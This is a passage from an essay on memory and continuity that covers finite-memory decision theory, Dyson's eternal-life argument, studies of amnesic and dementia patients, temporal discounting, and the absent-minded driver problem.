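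With unlimited memory, she could count the letters and become as certain as she liked. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, proved that an agent with a fixed number of states cannot, however long it watches. The limit depends on γ, which measures how strongly single observations can favour one hypothesis or the other. A supportive letter is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the majority supports the ban, and an opposing one is 0.4/0.6 times as likely. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives γ = 2.25. When both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the lowest long-run chance of error with *m* states is

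1/(1 + γ^((*m* − 1)/2)) = 1/(1 + 1.5^(*m* − 1)).

This error rate is 40% with two states, 16.5% with five, and 2.5% with ten. An archivist who went with the majority of the first 25 letters would be wrong about 15% of the time, less often than a five-state agent that had been reading letters for a thousand years. But 13 states are enough to bring the error below 1%, so the limit is severe only for very small memories or very weak evidence.

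An example with five states in a row shows where the errors come from. A supportive letter moves the agent one state to the right and an opposing letter moves it one to the left, unless it is already at that end. The agent decides according to which half of the row it is in, and guesses at random in the middle. In the long run it is wrong 27.5% of the time, because a few misleading letters can carry it across the middle.

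Hellman and Cover's design makes the end states sticky: an agent in one responds to a contrary letter only with a small probability. The agent therefore spends almost all its time at one end or the other, and about five (1.5⁴) times as long at the correct end as at the wrong one, which brings the error close to 16.5%. Making the ends stickier always reduces the error a little more, but if the agent could never leave them, it would stay permanently at the first end it reached. There is generally no best machine, because another can always come closer to the limit. In this design, the closer machines also take longer to settle down.

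These small probabilities require a source of randomness. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, showed that for any fixed number of states, there are problems in which every machine with that many states and no randomness does hardly better than guessing, while a two-state machine with randomness is almost always right. One could try to extract randomness from the machine's observations instead, but Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, point out that the machine would have to store the extracted bits, which could take a lot of memory.

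Smaller differences take more states to detect. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) considers how to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability *p* from one with probability *p* + ε. A machine can do appreciably better than guessing with a number of states proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/ε, and Hellman and Cover's theorem implies that no machine can do so with many fewer. If the archivist's letters were only half as informative, she would need roughly twice as many states.

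A clock changes this result too. Thomas Cover had earlier described a four-state machine that has access to the time and whose error approaches zero. Berg and colleagues, citing earlier papers, report in their survey that three states are enough. In the four-state case, the clock divides the letters into blocks. In half of the blocks the agent checks whether every letter supports the ban, and in the others it checks whether every letter opposes it. Whenever a block passes the test, the agent adopts the corresponding opinion. Four states can hold two yes-or-no facts, which might be the agent's current opinion and whether every letter in the current block has passed so far.

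Suppose there are 2ᵏ blocks of each kind with *k* letters, for every length *k*. If the majority supports the ban, the expected number of blocks with only supportive letters is 2ᵏ × 0.6ᵏ = 1.2ᵏ, which grows with *k*. The expected number with only opposing letters is 0.8ᵏ, which shrinks fast enough that only finitely many such blocks will ever occur, and the agent is permanently right after the last one.

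Berg and colleagues call such results absurd and therefore prefer to count the memory a clock requires. A clock that marks off longer and longer blocks forever needs memory that grows without limit. The result is less absurd for a real archivist with a calendar, because she doesn't have to supply the calendar's memory herself. The result still shows how much an apparently modest outside aid can contribute.

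### Differences an agent cannot use

Neyman looks for the smallest machine that can follow a given strategy. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, instead fixes the machine's size and asks which differences in its surroundings it could detect. He considers two pasts equivalent for agents with at most *m* states if no such agent, whatever it did next, could expect to observe anything different after one than after the other. Treating all equivalent pasts as one gives a unique smallest description of the world for agents of that size.

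For example, suppose a safe opens only after nine turns to the left followed by one to the right, and gives no sign of progress before then. An agent with five states, no clock and no source of randomness cannot open it, for the same reason that it cannot keep a ten-day deadline. The agent may once have seen someone put gold in the safe or leave it empty. Which of these it saw will never affect its later observations, because it will never see inside.

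With a clock, even a one-state agent could open the safe, because its rule could specify a direction for each step. Nixon gives a similar example of a one-state controller that listens at the first stage and opens a door at the second. He therefore distinguishes agents whose rules may refer to the time from those whose rules may not. His exact results are for agents with a clock, while most of his larger experiments use agents without one because these are easier to compute.

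His smallest description preserves everything relevant to a goal that depends only on what the agent observes and does, but it may leave out things that matter to a goal that depends on hidden facts. If the gold in the safe belongs to the agent, the agent is richer than if the safe is empty, even though it can never find out which is true. Promises often depend on hidden facts too. If a family wants its diary to stay private and a secret copy exists, the archivist has failed them even without ever seeing a sign of it.

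An agent can need more memory to forget a difference that no longer matters than to keep it. Ivanov (2025), in *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory*, gives an example in which an agent receives five signals, each a 0 or a 1, and then has to report whether it saw at least three 1s. A counter with four states (none, one, two, and three or more) is enough. After four signals, it no longer matters whether the agent has seen no 1s or one, since it cannot reach three in either case, but the counter still distinguishes them. To discard the difference then, the agent would need to know that only one signal was left, and keeping track of this would take more states than the counter has.

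This is consistent with Neyman's theorem, which is about a fixed strategy. Here the agent can choose among strategies that differ only after a series of signals that never occurs, such as one twenty signals long.

The archivist promised to refuse copies for thirty years. Without a calendar, ending the ban on the right day would take as many states as delivering the diary, while refusing forever would take only one. An agent with little memory may therefore have good reason to keep a rule that has expired. Ines kept her rule against having wine in the house after forgetting why she had made it, but she might also have kept it because checking whether it still applied was more trouble than following it.

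### Lives without end

The argument about deadlines also applies to entire lives. Suppose a system has *N* possible states, receives nothing from outside and always moves from a given state to the same next one. It must return to an earlier state within *N* steps, and from then on it repeats itself forever. Neyman uses this argument for automata that play against each other. A system of 14 on-off switches would repeat within 16,384 steps. A system of 300 switches that changed once a second could run for about 6 × 10⁸² years before repeating.

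Nothing inside such a system could show that it had been through the cycle before, because any sign of this would make its state different. If the system included someone with a sense of continuity, that sense would be exactly the same on the thousandth cycle as on the second.

An agent that receives fresh inputs doesn't have to repeat itself in this way. Even a one-state agent that reports the weather could avoid falling into a repeating cycle, as long as the weather did too. If the agent could also write in an endless notebook and read its entries later, the agent and notebook together would not be a finite-state system. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, similarly combines a finite automaton with an endless tape. The agent itself would still have only finitely many states, so if it ran forever it would return to at least one of them infinitely often.

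The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, asked whether life could continue for ever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that a living thing could take a different physical form and work at lower and lower temperatures. Its thoughts would slow in proportion to the temperature, but it would not notice. The energy it used per second would fall with the square of the temperature. Because cold bodies shed waste heat poorly, it would also have to hibernate for an increasing share of the time. Dyson calculated that a society of such beings could have infinite experience on a finite amount of energy. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, the energy needed was about what the Sun radiates in eight hours.

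He was less satisfied with the prospects for memory. He wrote that "to be immortal with a finite memory is highly unsatisfactory", because one would eventually have to erase every trace of one's origins to make room for new experience.

This goes too far, since an agent can reserve part of a finite memory for its origins and reuse the rest, as Methuselah could have done for his youth. But a finite memory can't keep a permanent record of an unlimited number of events. Dyson's worry is also stronger if copying is unreliable. With a fixed number of copies and a constant chance of error, the chance that a record survives for ever is zero. For a record to have any chance of lasting for ever, the number of copies must keep growing, though it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds of copying.

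Dyson thought that memory could grow at about that rate. The number of atoms available limits a digital memory, but he suggested storing information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expanded, the angle could be measured to more significant digits, and the number of digits would grow as the logarithm of time. If the universe had to become ten times older for each additional digit, the second additional digit would arrive when it was a hundred times its present age. An immortal society could therefore keep adding to its permanent archive, but it would have to be extremely selective.

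Two decades later, Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that no civilization can keep having new experiences forever. One reason is that the universe's expansion appears to be accelerating. If a constant energy of empty space drives the acceleration, life cannot operate below a certain temperature without using energy for refrigeration, which rules out Dyson's proposal that life slow down endlessly. Acceleration would also spoil an archive written in the positions of receding stars. Krauss and Starkman estimate that everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will become undetectable in a little more than two trillion years.

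Krauss and Starkman also offer an argument that does not depend on accelerating expansion. They calculate that a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy and matter in any expanding universe, apart from speculative possibilities such as creating new universes. Its memory is therefore finite, and to learn anything new it must eventually erase something old. Erasure produces heat and so uses up energy. A civilization that never erased anything might in principle avoid using this energy, but it could perform only finitely many different computations. Krauss and Starkman describe this as an "eternal reshuffling of the same data" and decline to call it life.

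That last step is partly a decision about words. If an agent persists as long as the same capacity for experience continues, then the agent in the loop lives for ever, even though it has only a finite number of different experiences. Dyson evidently thought that such a life would not be worth wanting.

The other dispute is over whether a finite body has only finitely many usable states. Krauss and Starkman say that an infinite series of computations that erase information would need an infinite series of states, each lower in energy than the last, and that no finite system has such a series. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson later defended the core of his argument by replacing digital computers with analog ones, which store information in continuous quantities. It adds that his scenario still fails if the expansion of the universe continues to accelerate.

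Krauss and Starkman also object to hibernation. A sleeping society needs an alarm clock to wake it on time, and the clock needs energy to run, so it faces the same limits as the sleepers. Even without those limits, any clock built from a finite number of parts will eventually fail, and if nobody is awake to repair it, the society will never wake up.

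## What amnesia and dementia show

Surgery, infection and dementia sometimes destroy most of one kind of memory and leave the others. Researchers have studied people with such losses to test two claims that many psychologists have believed. The first is that recalling the past sustains our sense of continuity, so losing recall should break it. The second is that we look ahead by drawing on events we have lived through, so someone who can't recall last year should struggle to plan for next year, or to care about it.

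### Four people without recall

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, had severe epilepsy. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon tried to cure it by removing the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) recounts that afterwards he could not learn to recognise the staff who attended to him several times a day, or find his way to the bathroom. He kept his intelligence, his vocabulary and a few stories from his youth, which he told over and over. He could also learn new skills. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over three days, though each day he thought he had never tried it before.

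Kent Cochrane, known as K.C., injured his brain in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. Afterwards he could not recall any event from his life, including those before the accident, but he could still play chess and knew which schools he had attended. The injury had also made him quieter. When Endel Tulving later asked him to rate his own personality, he described himself as he was after the injury, and his ratings agreed well with his mother's ratings of him. He had somehow learned what he was now like without remembering anything he had done since the accident.

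Stanley Klein's patient D.B. was in his late seventies when his heart stopped during a basketball game, leaving his brain short of oxygen. He too lost all recall of his own experiences but could still describe his character. His ratings of himself matched his daughter's ratings of him about as closely as healthy old people's self-ratings match their children's ratings of them.

In 1985, a viral brain infection left Clive Wearing, a British musician, unable to remember an event for more than seconds or minutes. He could still play the piano and conduct a choir, and he greeted his wife Deborah with joy each time she came into the room. He filled a diary with claims that he was now awake for the first time. He recognised his handwriting in earlier entries but insisted that he had not been conscious when he wrote them, and he often crossed them out. Wearing believed only his latest entry, whereas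 Otto, the man with the notebook, could rely on his entries as he would on memories.

None of the four seems to have concluded that his life had only just begun. Tippett, Prebble and Addis (2018), in *The Persistence of the Self over Time in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, point out that H.M. worried about what he might have done and forgotten, and about how his present actions might affect the future. The worry about the past makes sense only if he assumed that he had existed during the time he couldn't remember. Wearing compared the time before each awakening to death, but he spoke of it as an interruption in his own life. These are only remarks that a few patients happened to make, however, and Tippett and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied systematically what amnesic people believe about their own persistence.

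### Waking without having slept

*Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) was the first study devoted to the feeling of having just woken that Wearing described. It reports on three patients at a hospital in Toulouse who had severe amnesia because an autoimmune disease had inflamed the hippocampus on both sides. They could talk and follow an interview, but one of them forgot things within seconds or minutes and got none of five questions about the date right. Each reported suddenly coming to from time to time. A man of 50 said he had just realised he was in the room and had not been aware of being there before. A man of 45 felt as if he had woken from a three-minute nap. A woman of 54 said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today." None of them had been asleep. The two men found the experience strange, while the woman,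 like Wearing, seemed to accept it.

Servais and colleagues suggest that the damage stops patients from linking a conscious moment to the one just before it, so that the present feels like a new beginning. They call this an impairment of the stream of consciousness, after William James's description of consciousness as an unbroken stream. Their suggestion challenges the view that retention, the awareness of what has just passed, is enough to make a day feel continuous. The patients understood questions and answered in sentences, so they must have retained the start of a sentence until its end. Either their retention failed briefly between sentences, or a day feels continuous only with something that lasts longer, such as the ability to recall coming into the room.

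A plainer explanation is that patients may infer they have been asleep because they don't know how they got where they are. H.M. used to say that his state was "like waking from a dream", which the researchers who reported it in 1968 described as a stock phrase. Servais and colleagues reply that their patients spoke in sudden bursts, in varying words and often with obvious puzzlement. But patients could also make the inference in bursts, whenever they happened to wonder where they were.

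On either explanation, something besides the loss of recall must be involved, because people with Alzheimer's disease or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia caused by a lack of vitamin B1, do not usually report such awakenings. Servais and colleagues suspect that it matters how suddenly the damage occurs and how far it spreads beyond the hippocampus. The woman also had temporal-lobe epilepsy, which can itself cause brief strange feelings, though recordings from the two men showed no epileptic activity. The team did not systematically test how the patients judged the passing of time, and it presents its account as a hypothesis.

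Even at these moments, the patients did not think they were new people. The woman said, "I haven't seen or heard from myself in forever." She had lost the feeling of unbroken consciousness, but she still thought of herself as someone who had existed before the break.

### Are you the same person?

Tippett and colleagues distinguish two ways in which memory might support a sense of continuity. Re-living an event gives you the experience of having been there. Semantic memory can supply a life story, a factual account of who you were and how you became who you are. Alzheimer's disease damages the ability to re-live events early in its course. If a life story alone is enough for a sense of continuity, patients who can still tell one should go on believing they are the same person.

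To test this, the researchers interviewed 15 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, 15 with mild cognitive impairment (memory loss that falls short of dementia) and 25 healthy people. Each group's average age was around 80. Participants told their life stories in four chapters, with ten minutes for each. About a week later, they described who they were now and who they had been in their early twenties, then said whether they were still the same person and why. Raters who did not know which group a speaker belonged to scored the explanations on five levels. At the lowest level, people pointed to a habit that had stayed the same and ignored everything that had changed. At the highest, they weighed several theories of what might make someone the same person.

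| | Healthy | Mild cognitive impairment | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that they were the same person | 11 of 25 | 7 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Gave the simplest kind of explanation | 16% | 14% | 50% |
| Statements in the life story that linked an event to the self | 7.1% | 5.7% | 5.3% |

(One person in each patient group was too tired to finish the second interview.)

The people with Alzheimer's disease were as ready as the healthy ones to say that they were the same person. One of them, who scored only 10 out of 30 on a standard test of mental function, reported feeling the same without knowing why. The patients' life stories were harder to follow and explained less about how one event led to another, but they mentioned about as many of the usual milestones, such as marriage and the birth of children. Tippett and colleagues conclude that a thin story built on such milestones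 is enough for a firm belief that one is the same person, but not for a good explanation of why.

The samples are too small to show that Alzheimer's makes no difference. The gap of six percentage points between the Alzheimer's group and the healthy group has a 95% margin of error of about 33 points, so the study could easily have missed a substantial loss of confidence.

The results also fit the theory less well than the conclusion suggests. If life stories support people's belief that they are the same person, those with better stories should hold it more firmly. But within the Alzheimer's group, people with more causally coherent stories were less likely to say that they were the same person, a very strong correlation (−0.84). Healthy participants showed no such pattern. The study shows that people with Alzheimer's disease can have thin life stories and still firmly believe they are the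 same person, but not that the stories support the belief. It is equally compatible with Klein's view that people feel they are the same person without consulting any evidence.

The question itself may better explain the odd correlation. More than half of the healthy participants said that they were not the same person as in their twenties, or gave a mixed answer. Like the colleague who remarked on the archivist's illness, they probably meant only that they had changed, and people who can explain how events changed them are more likely to say so. Tippett and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Someone may call herself a fundamentally different person while still believing that all the changes happened to her. The interview therefore measures at least two things, whether people think they have changed and whether they think they are still the person those changes happened to. Philosophers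 are interested in the second, which probably almost nobody in the study doubted.

Davis and colleagues think that a sense of continuity has so many supports that it fails only when nearly all of them do. Besides memory, they list habits, bodily feelings, familiar places and a life that stays on its expected course. Consistent with this view, older adults recall events less well than younger ones but tend to report stronger continuity. The case of R., a man with severe amnesia, also fits. He has extensive damage to the insula, a brain region that monitors the inside of the body, yet Carissa Philippi and colleagues found in 2012 that his self-awareness was largely intact. But direct evidence from amnesia is scarce. Davis and colleagues cite studies in which continuity survived a serious loss of recall, but all of them concern dementia except an unpublished master's thesis from 2020, which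 concerns amnesia.

Most of the patients in this research still had semantic memory, lifelong habits and relatives who treated them as the people they had always been. Testing whether the sense of continuity needs any of these would require interviewing patients who had also lost knowledge of their own lives, in unfamiliar surroundings and before anyone told them who they were. The interviewer would ask "Have you changed?" and "Was it you that this happened to?" as separate questions. If such patients still assumed that an unknown past was theirs, the feeling would not depend on stored facts about oneself. If they said they had no idea whose past it was, while patients who had lost only recall readily claimed theirs, the feeling would depend on semantic memory.

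### What families notice

Relatives often say that a person with dementia is no longer herself. To find out why, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 family members and carers for *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). The patients had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia (which often alters personality before it affects memory) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (which mainly destroys control of movement). Respondents reported the patient's symptoms and answered questions about identity, such as whether the patient now seemed like a stranger.

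Carers of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in identity. In Strohminger and Nichols's statistical model of the answers, moral decline, such as a loss of honesty or compassion, was the main predictor of such change. Memory loss had no measurable effect after controlling for the other symptoms. The perceived change in identity also explained why relationships between patients and carers had got worse.

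The carers probably weren't judging whether the patient was numerically the same person. If they were, this would be strong evidence against Locke. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that studies of this kind measure how similar a person seems to her former self. A 2015 experiment by Kevin Tobia supports their view. He told participants about Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron bar through the front of his brain in 1848. Participants were more inclined to say that Gage had become a different person if the story made him crueller than if it made him kinder, but whether he was numerically the same person can't depend on whether the change was for the better.

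The survey is more useful as evidence about commitments. Relatives want to know whether they can still rely on the person, and forgetfulness can in some ways make someone less unreliable than callousness does. If the archivist developed frontotemporal dementia, she might remember her promise in detail and sell the diary anyway. If she developed Alzheimer's disease instead, she might forget the family altogether but still feel that it would be wrong to let a stranger copy someone's private diary.

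Research on dementia gives some support to the idea that dispositions can outlast recall. *The Seven Selves of Dementia* (Bomilcar, Bertrand and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that people with dementia keep expressive gestures and appropriate emotional reactions to films, and sometimes the ability to draw, even when the disease is severe. Some who deny that anything is wrong with them still avoid driving in unfamiliar places. In one experiment, people with Alzheimer's disease could not predict how well they would remember a list, but they spent less time on items they had already studied, so information they could not report was still guiding their behaviour.

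Such findings have changed how researchers speak about dementia. Van Woerkum-Rooker (2025), in *Concepts of self in dementia research*, reviews 13 earlier reviews and describes a shift away from the belief that the disease gradually destroys the self, which owes much to Locke's emphasis on reflection. Researchers now tend to include bodily, social and reflective aspects of the self, some of which last longer than others. This change may well improve care. But with so many aspects included, some part of "the self" is bound to survive, and van Woerkum-Rooker states that the classification is not a theory of what the self is. Animalists and memory theorists could accept all these findings and still disagree about whether a patient with advanced dementia persists. An argument about which links matter might change their minds, as might a reason to reject one of the imaginary cases on which their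 theories rest.

### Imagining tomorrow

In the 1980s, Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. K.C. did not know, and said his mind was blank in the same way as when he tried to recall the day before. Tulving concluded that remembering the past and imagining the future are one capacity, which he called mental time travel. D.B.'s case seemed to support this. He could not picture or describe anything he had done or might do, though he could discuss news events from earlier decades and problems the world might face in the coming years.

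In 2007, Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain to imagine scenes, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay, and describe them in as much detail as possible. Four of the five gave much thinner and more fragmented descriptions than healthy people did. Most of the scenes were not set in the future and had nothing to do with the patients' own lives. As McCormick and colleagues explain, this suggests that the hippocampus may help us construct coherent scenes, which we need to do to recall a party, plan one or make one up, rather than support mental time travel as such.

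On this account, Tulving was right that the two abilities tend to fail together, but time is not what they have in common. McCormick and colleagues also cite studies that disagree. Larry Squire and colleagues reported in 2010 that their patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events as well as healthy people. They suspected that patients who couldn't had wider damage.

Semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge, fits less well with the claim that there is a single capacity. Liu, Bulley and Irish (2021), in *Subjective Time in Dementia*, report that patients can recall recent events fairly well but have marked difficulty imagining events in the near future, so recall is not sufficient for imagining the future. Patients seem to lack the general knowledge from which to build a new event. In one study, though, they could imagine events that relatives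 had chosen as likely to happen within the next year.

Whether people need to be able to recall events to imagine new scenes remains open. A patient who had never been able to recall events but could imagine new scenes in full would show that they don't. A man called Jon may be an example. He suffered damage to both hippocampi soon after birth and has very poor episodic memory, but in a study published in 2010 he imagined scenes about as richly as healthy people did. However, he has some working hippocampal tissue left, which may support his imagination.

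### Waiting for money

You can care about next year without picturing it. Psychologists often measure such care by offering people a smaller sum of money now or a larger sum later. Most people discount the later sum, meaning that they treat it as worth less because they have to wait. Houser (2025), in *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain*, gives the standard formula:

*V* = *R*/(1 + *kD*)

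*R* is the later sum, *D* is the delay, and *V* is the immediate sum that the person would find just as attractive. *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 now, and if *k* is 0.05, it is worth about $17.

In 2012, Donna Kwan, Carl Craver, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues reported that the amnesic patient K.C. discounted delayed money at a rate within the normal range, and as consistently as healthy people. He did so even though he could not imagine what he would do with the money or say why he preferred to wait. If people needed to imagine the future in order to value it, he should have taken the immediate money nearly every time. The group found much the same in other amnesic patients in 2013. Seinstra, Grzymek and Kalenscher (2015), in *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice*, accept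 that people can therefore discount normally without an intact hippocampus.

Craver and colleagues went further in 2014 and rejected researchers' frequent description of people with episodic amnesia as "stuck in time". K.C. understood that time passes, could place himself in relation to his own past and future, and had ordinary attitudes towards both. He could also reason about the long-term consequences of decisions.

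His choices bear on Parfit's argument about distant selves. The man who would receive the money would not remember choosing it, and K.C. had no recollections to pass on to him. If concern automatically depended on links of episodic memory, K.C. would not have cared about that man. The two were still linked in other ways, such as by character, and Parfit was asking what it is rational to care about. But the case does show that a person can still care about his future when he can no longer recall or imagine his life.

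In several experiments that Houser cites, however, rats with hippocampal damage discounted delayed rewards more steeply than healthy rats. These results may conflict with K.C.'s less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. A rat can only learn that the larger reward takes ten seconds by waiting for it, trial after trial, and a damaged hippocampus could interfere with that learning. K.C. was told the delay and could use what he knew about money and months. Researchers could test this explanation by having amnesic people learn short delays by experience, as rats do. If these people became impatient, the difference would lie in the task. If they remained as patient as healthy people, it would more likely lie in the species or in the exact damage.

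Imagining the future does seem to make people more patient if they can do it. Healthy young adults discount future money less steeply when the experimenter reminds them of an event they have planned for the day it would arrive. Seinstra and colleagues describe a study in which prompts to imagine spending the money made healthy people more patient but had no effect on amnesic patients. So amnesic patients may start with normal foresight but lack one way of extending it. The result may depend on the prompt, since Liu and colleagues report that reminders of patients' own plans may help them too. Knowing about a future event, such as a niece's wedding, could be a reason to save even for someone who can't picture it.

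Dementia often disturbs these choices more than amnesia does. Liu and colleagues find fairly consistent evidence that people with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, the form that mainly affects behaviour, discount delayed rewards much more steeply than normal. In one study, which offered everyday goods (for example, a packet of crisps now or a restaurant meal in a month) as well as money, these patients preferred the smaller reward at every delay from one month to ten years. In Alzheimer's disease, discounting seems to be slightly steeper than normal, though the results of several studies contradict this. Some of this may reflect distorted timing, since a reward seems worth less when the wait for it feels longer. But nobody knows whether misjudging seconds in a laboratory affects how people think about months.

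In *Links between autobiographical memory richness and temporal discounting in older adults*, Lempert, MacNear and colleagues (2020) note that people with semantic dementia also discount future rewards more steeply than people with amnesia from hippocampal damage. How far ahead people look, at least where money is concerned, therefore appears to depend more on general knowledge and what they value than on recall. This comparison is rough, because dementia rarely damages just one ability.

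Studies of healthy older people have not clarified whether recall affects patience. Lempert and colleagues tested 34 people and found that those whose memories contained more details of time, place and sensation were more patient (a correlation of −0.48 with the rate of discounting). But recalling happy memories just before choosing did not make them more patient. In a smaller group who had brain scans, people with a thicker entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, tended to be more patient and have more detailed memories, so a healthy brain may be good for both. Seinstra and colleagues found no clear relationship in 58 older adults. Better memory of one's own life was associated with more patience in men but less in women.

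Choosing between two stated sums is also an easy test of foresight, because the experimenter has already worked out the outcomes. An amnesic patient who waits for $100 might still fail to order heating oil in September, because nobody has told him that he will be cold in January. A better test would offer amnesic patients choices with real consequences whose value they had to work out for themselves, and would pool enough patients from many clinics to detect a moderate difference. If they did as well as healthy people, recall would be unnecessary even for working out future consequences, which K.C.'s choices have not shown. If they did well only when someone spelled out the consequences, they would still care about the future as much as anyone, but would often fail to foresee what they would need.

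### Forgetting to do it

Someone who cares about the future can still miss an appointment. In one task that Liu and colleagues describe, the patient has to tell the examiner after 15 minutes that it is time for a break. People with Alzheimer's disease often fail to speak up at the right moment, and often can't say what they were supposed to do. Their carers report that at home, too, patients decide to do something in a few minutes and then forget. Such lapses can make it hard to take medicine on time or keep a doctor's appointment. People with frontotemporal dementia do about as badly.

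More surprisingly, eight people with semantic dementia performed normally on tasks tied to a time but poorly on tasks tied to an event. They had a large clock in view during the test, as well as pen and paper. People with this disease often watch the clock in daily life too, which would help them follow an instruction to do something at three o'clock but not one to do it when the telephone rings. Liu and colleagues point out that a clock helps only those who realise they need it, and that damage to the front of the brain may remove that insight.

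In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described an amnesic patient whom he had pricked with a pin hidden in his hand when she shook it. Later she did not remember this, but she refused to take his hand again. When he asked why, she could say only that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. She had acquired something like a standing rule and acted on it, although she could not recall where it came from.

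If the archivist lost her memory, her promises might therefore fail one by one. Her ban on copying could last as a habit, as H.M.'s skill with the mirror did. She would be more likely to forget her promise to write to the family if a second volume turned up, because nothing would remind her of it in the meantime. She might still deliver the diary in 2056 if she had a calendar and someone to send her to it. But these are guesses from short laboratory tasks and single cases. Claparède's patient had learned from a sharp pain, whereas the archivist only gave her word. In ordinary life, carers also fill pill boxes and make telephone calls, so it is hard to tell how much of a patient's reliability is her own.

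Researchers could test how much recall commitments need by giving amnesic patients a prohibition, an instruction tied to an event, and a deadline. The patients would practise each until they followed it easily, and researchers would check months later whether they still followed it without help from their carers. If patients kept all three but could not recall agreeing to them, commitments would need much less recall than most people suppose. If only the prohibition lasted, long commitments would be most reliable when someone could turn them into habits.

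## Planning when you know you will forget

K.C. had no chance to prepare for his amnesia, but people who know what they are likely to forget can plan around it. The archivist can write down her promise. Planning is harder if you can't leave yourself a note and won't know later how much of the plan you have already carried out. Decision theorists say an agent has imperfect recall when it loses information it once had, and they disagree about whether such an agent can stand by its own best plan.

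### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he can't turn back and has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't be able to tell whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this in the bar, but the problem doesn't allow him any external aids.

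If he can't choose at random, he has only two plans. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so he decides to continue. Then he reaches an exit. His plan takes him past both, so he thinks it equally likely that this is the first or the second. Exiting now has an expected value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets at the motel. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach an exit. But if this reasoning convinces him now, it would also have convinced him at the first exit, and he would have left the highway there. So this must be the first exit, and he should continue, which returns him to his original plan and the same argument for changing it.

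He can do better by choosing at random. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit he reaches. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

*V*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, so the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3, which yields 4/3.

The trouble returns on the road. In 900 trips on this plan he reaches the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times, so when he sees an exit he gives a probability of 0.6 to its being the first. If he now picks a new *p* to use from here on, he expects

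0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*).

Keeping to his plan of continuing with probability 2/3 gives 1.6, but the best choice is 1/3, which gives 1.8, so he now wants to change his plan. If he did this at every exit, he would average *V*(1/3) = 1 per trip, the same as if he never exited.

The recalculation assumes that he followed the old plan until now and will follow the new one from here. If he would have made the same change at the first exit, he is wrong to use 0.6. The right figure is 0.75, which makes the best *p* 1/2. That changes the figure again, and the successive values of *p* settle at 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent strategy, meaning the only one he would not want to change on reaching an exit. But it is worth only 1.19, less than the best plan.

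One reliable bit of memory, recording whether the driver has passed an exit, would solve the problem. If he could move a ring from one hand to the other as he passed the first exit, he would get home every time and receive 4. Even if he forgot to move the ring on eight trips out of nine, he would still average 4/3. But Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* shows that in some variants of the problem an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

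### What the driver can decide at an exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. At one exit the driver can decide only what to do there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he would continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and that he gives a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. His options are then worth:

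- exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- continue: 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

They are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

*The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion note, explains how the odds can change when nobody has learned anything new. A passenger sits in a car that leaves the highway with probability ½ at each of two exits. Before the trip, her chance of passing both is 1/4. At an exit, not knowing which one it is, she should put it at 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits is then a bad buy at the start and a good buy at an exit. Buying one at every exit earns her $5 a trip on average, even though changing her odds sounds like a mistake, since she knew she would reach an exit. She profits because she buys only one ticket when the car leaves at the first exit, and both of her tickets win when it passes both.

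This note convincingly explains the change in the odds, but the argument about the driver's choice has two weaknesses. Because his options are exactly equal, he has no more reason to keep to his plan than to exit for certain. The argument also depends on his having a coin or some other source of chance. A forum post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, points out that without one, no choice passes the test, because whatever he would do at the other exit, he should do the opposite at this one. The post asks why he shouldn't just remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out.

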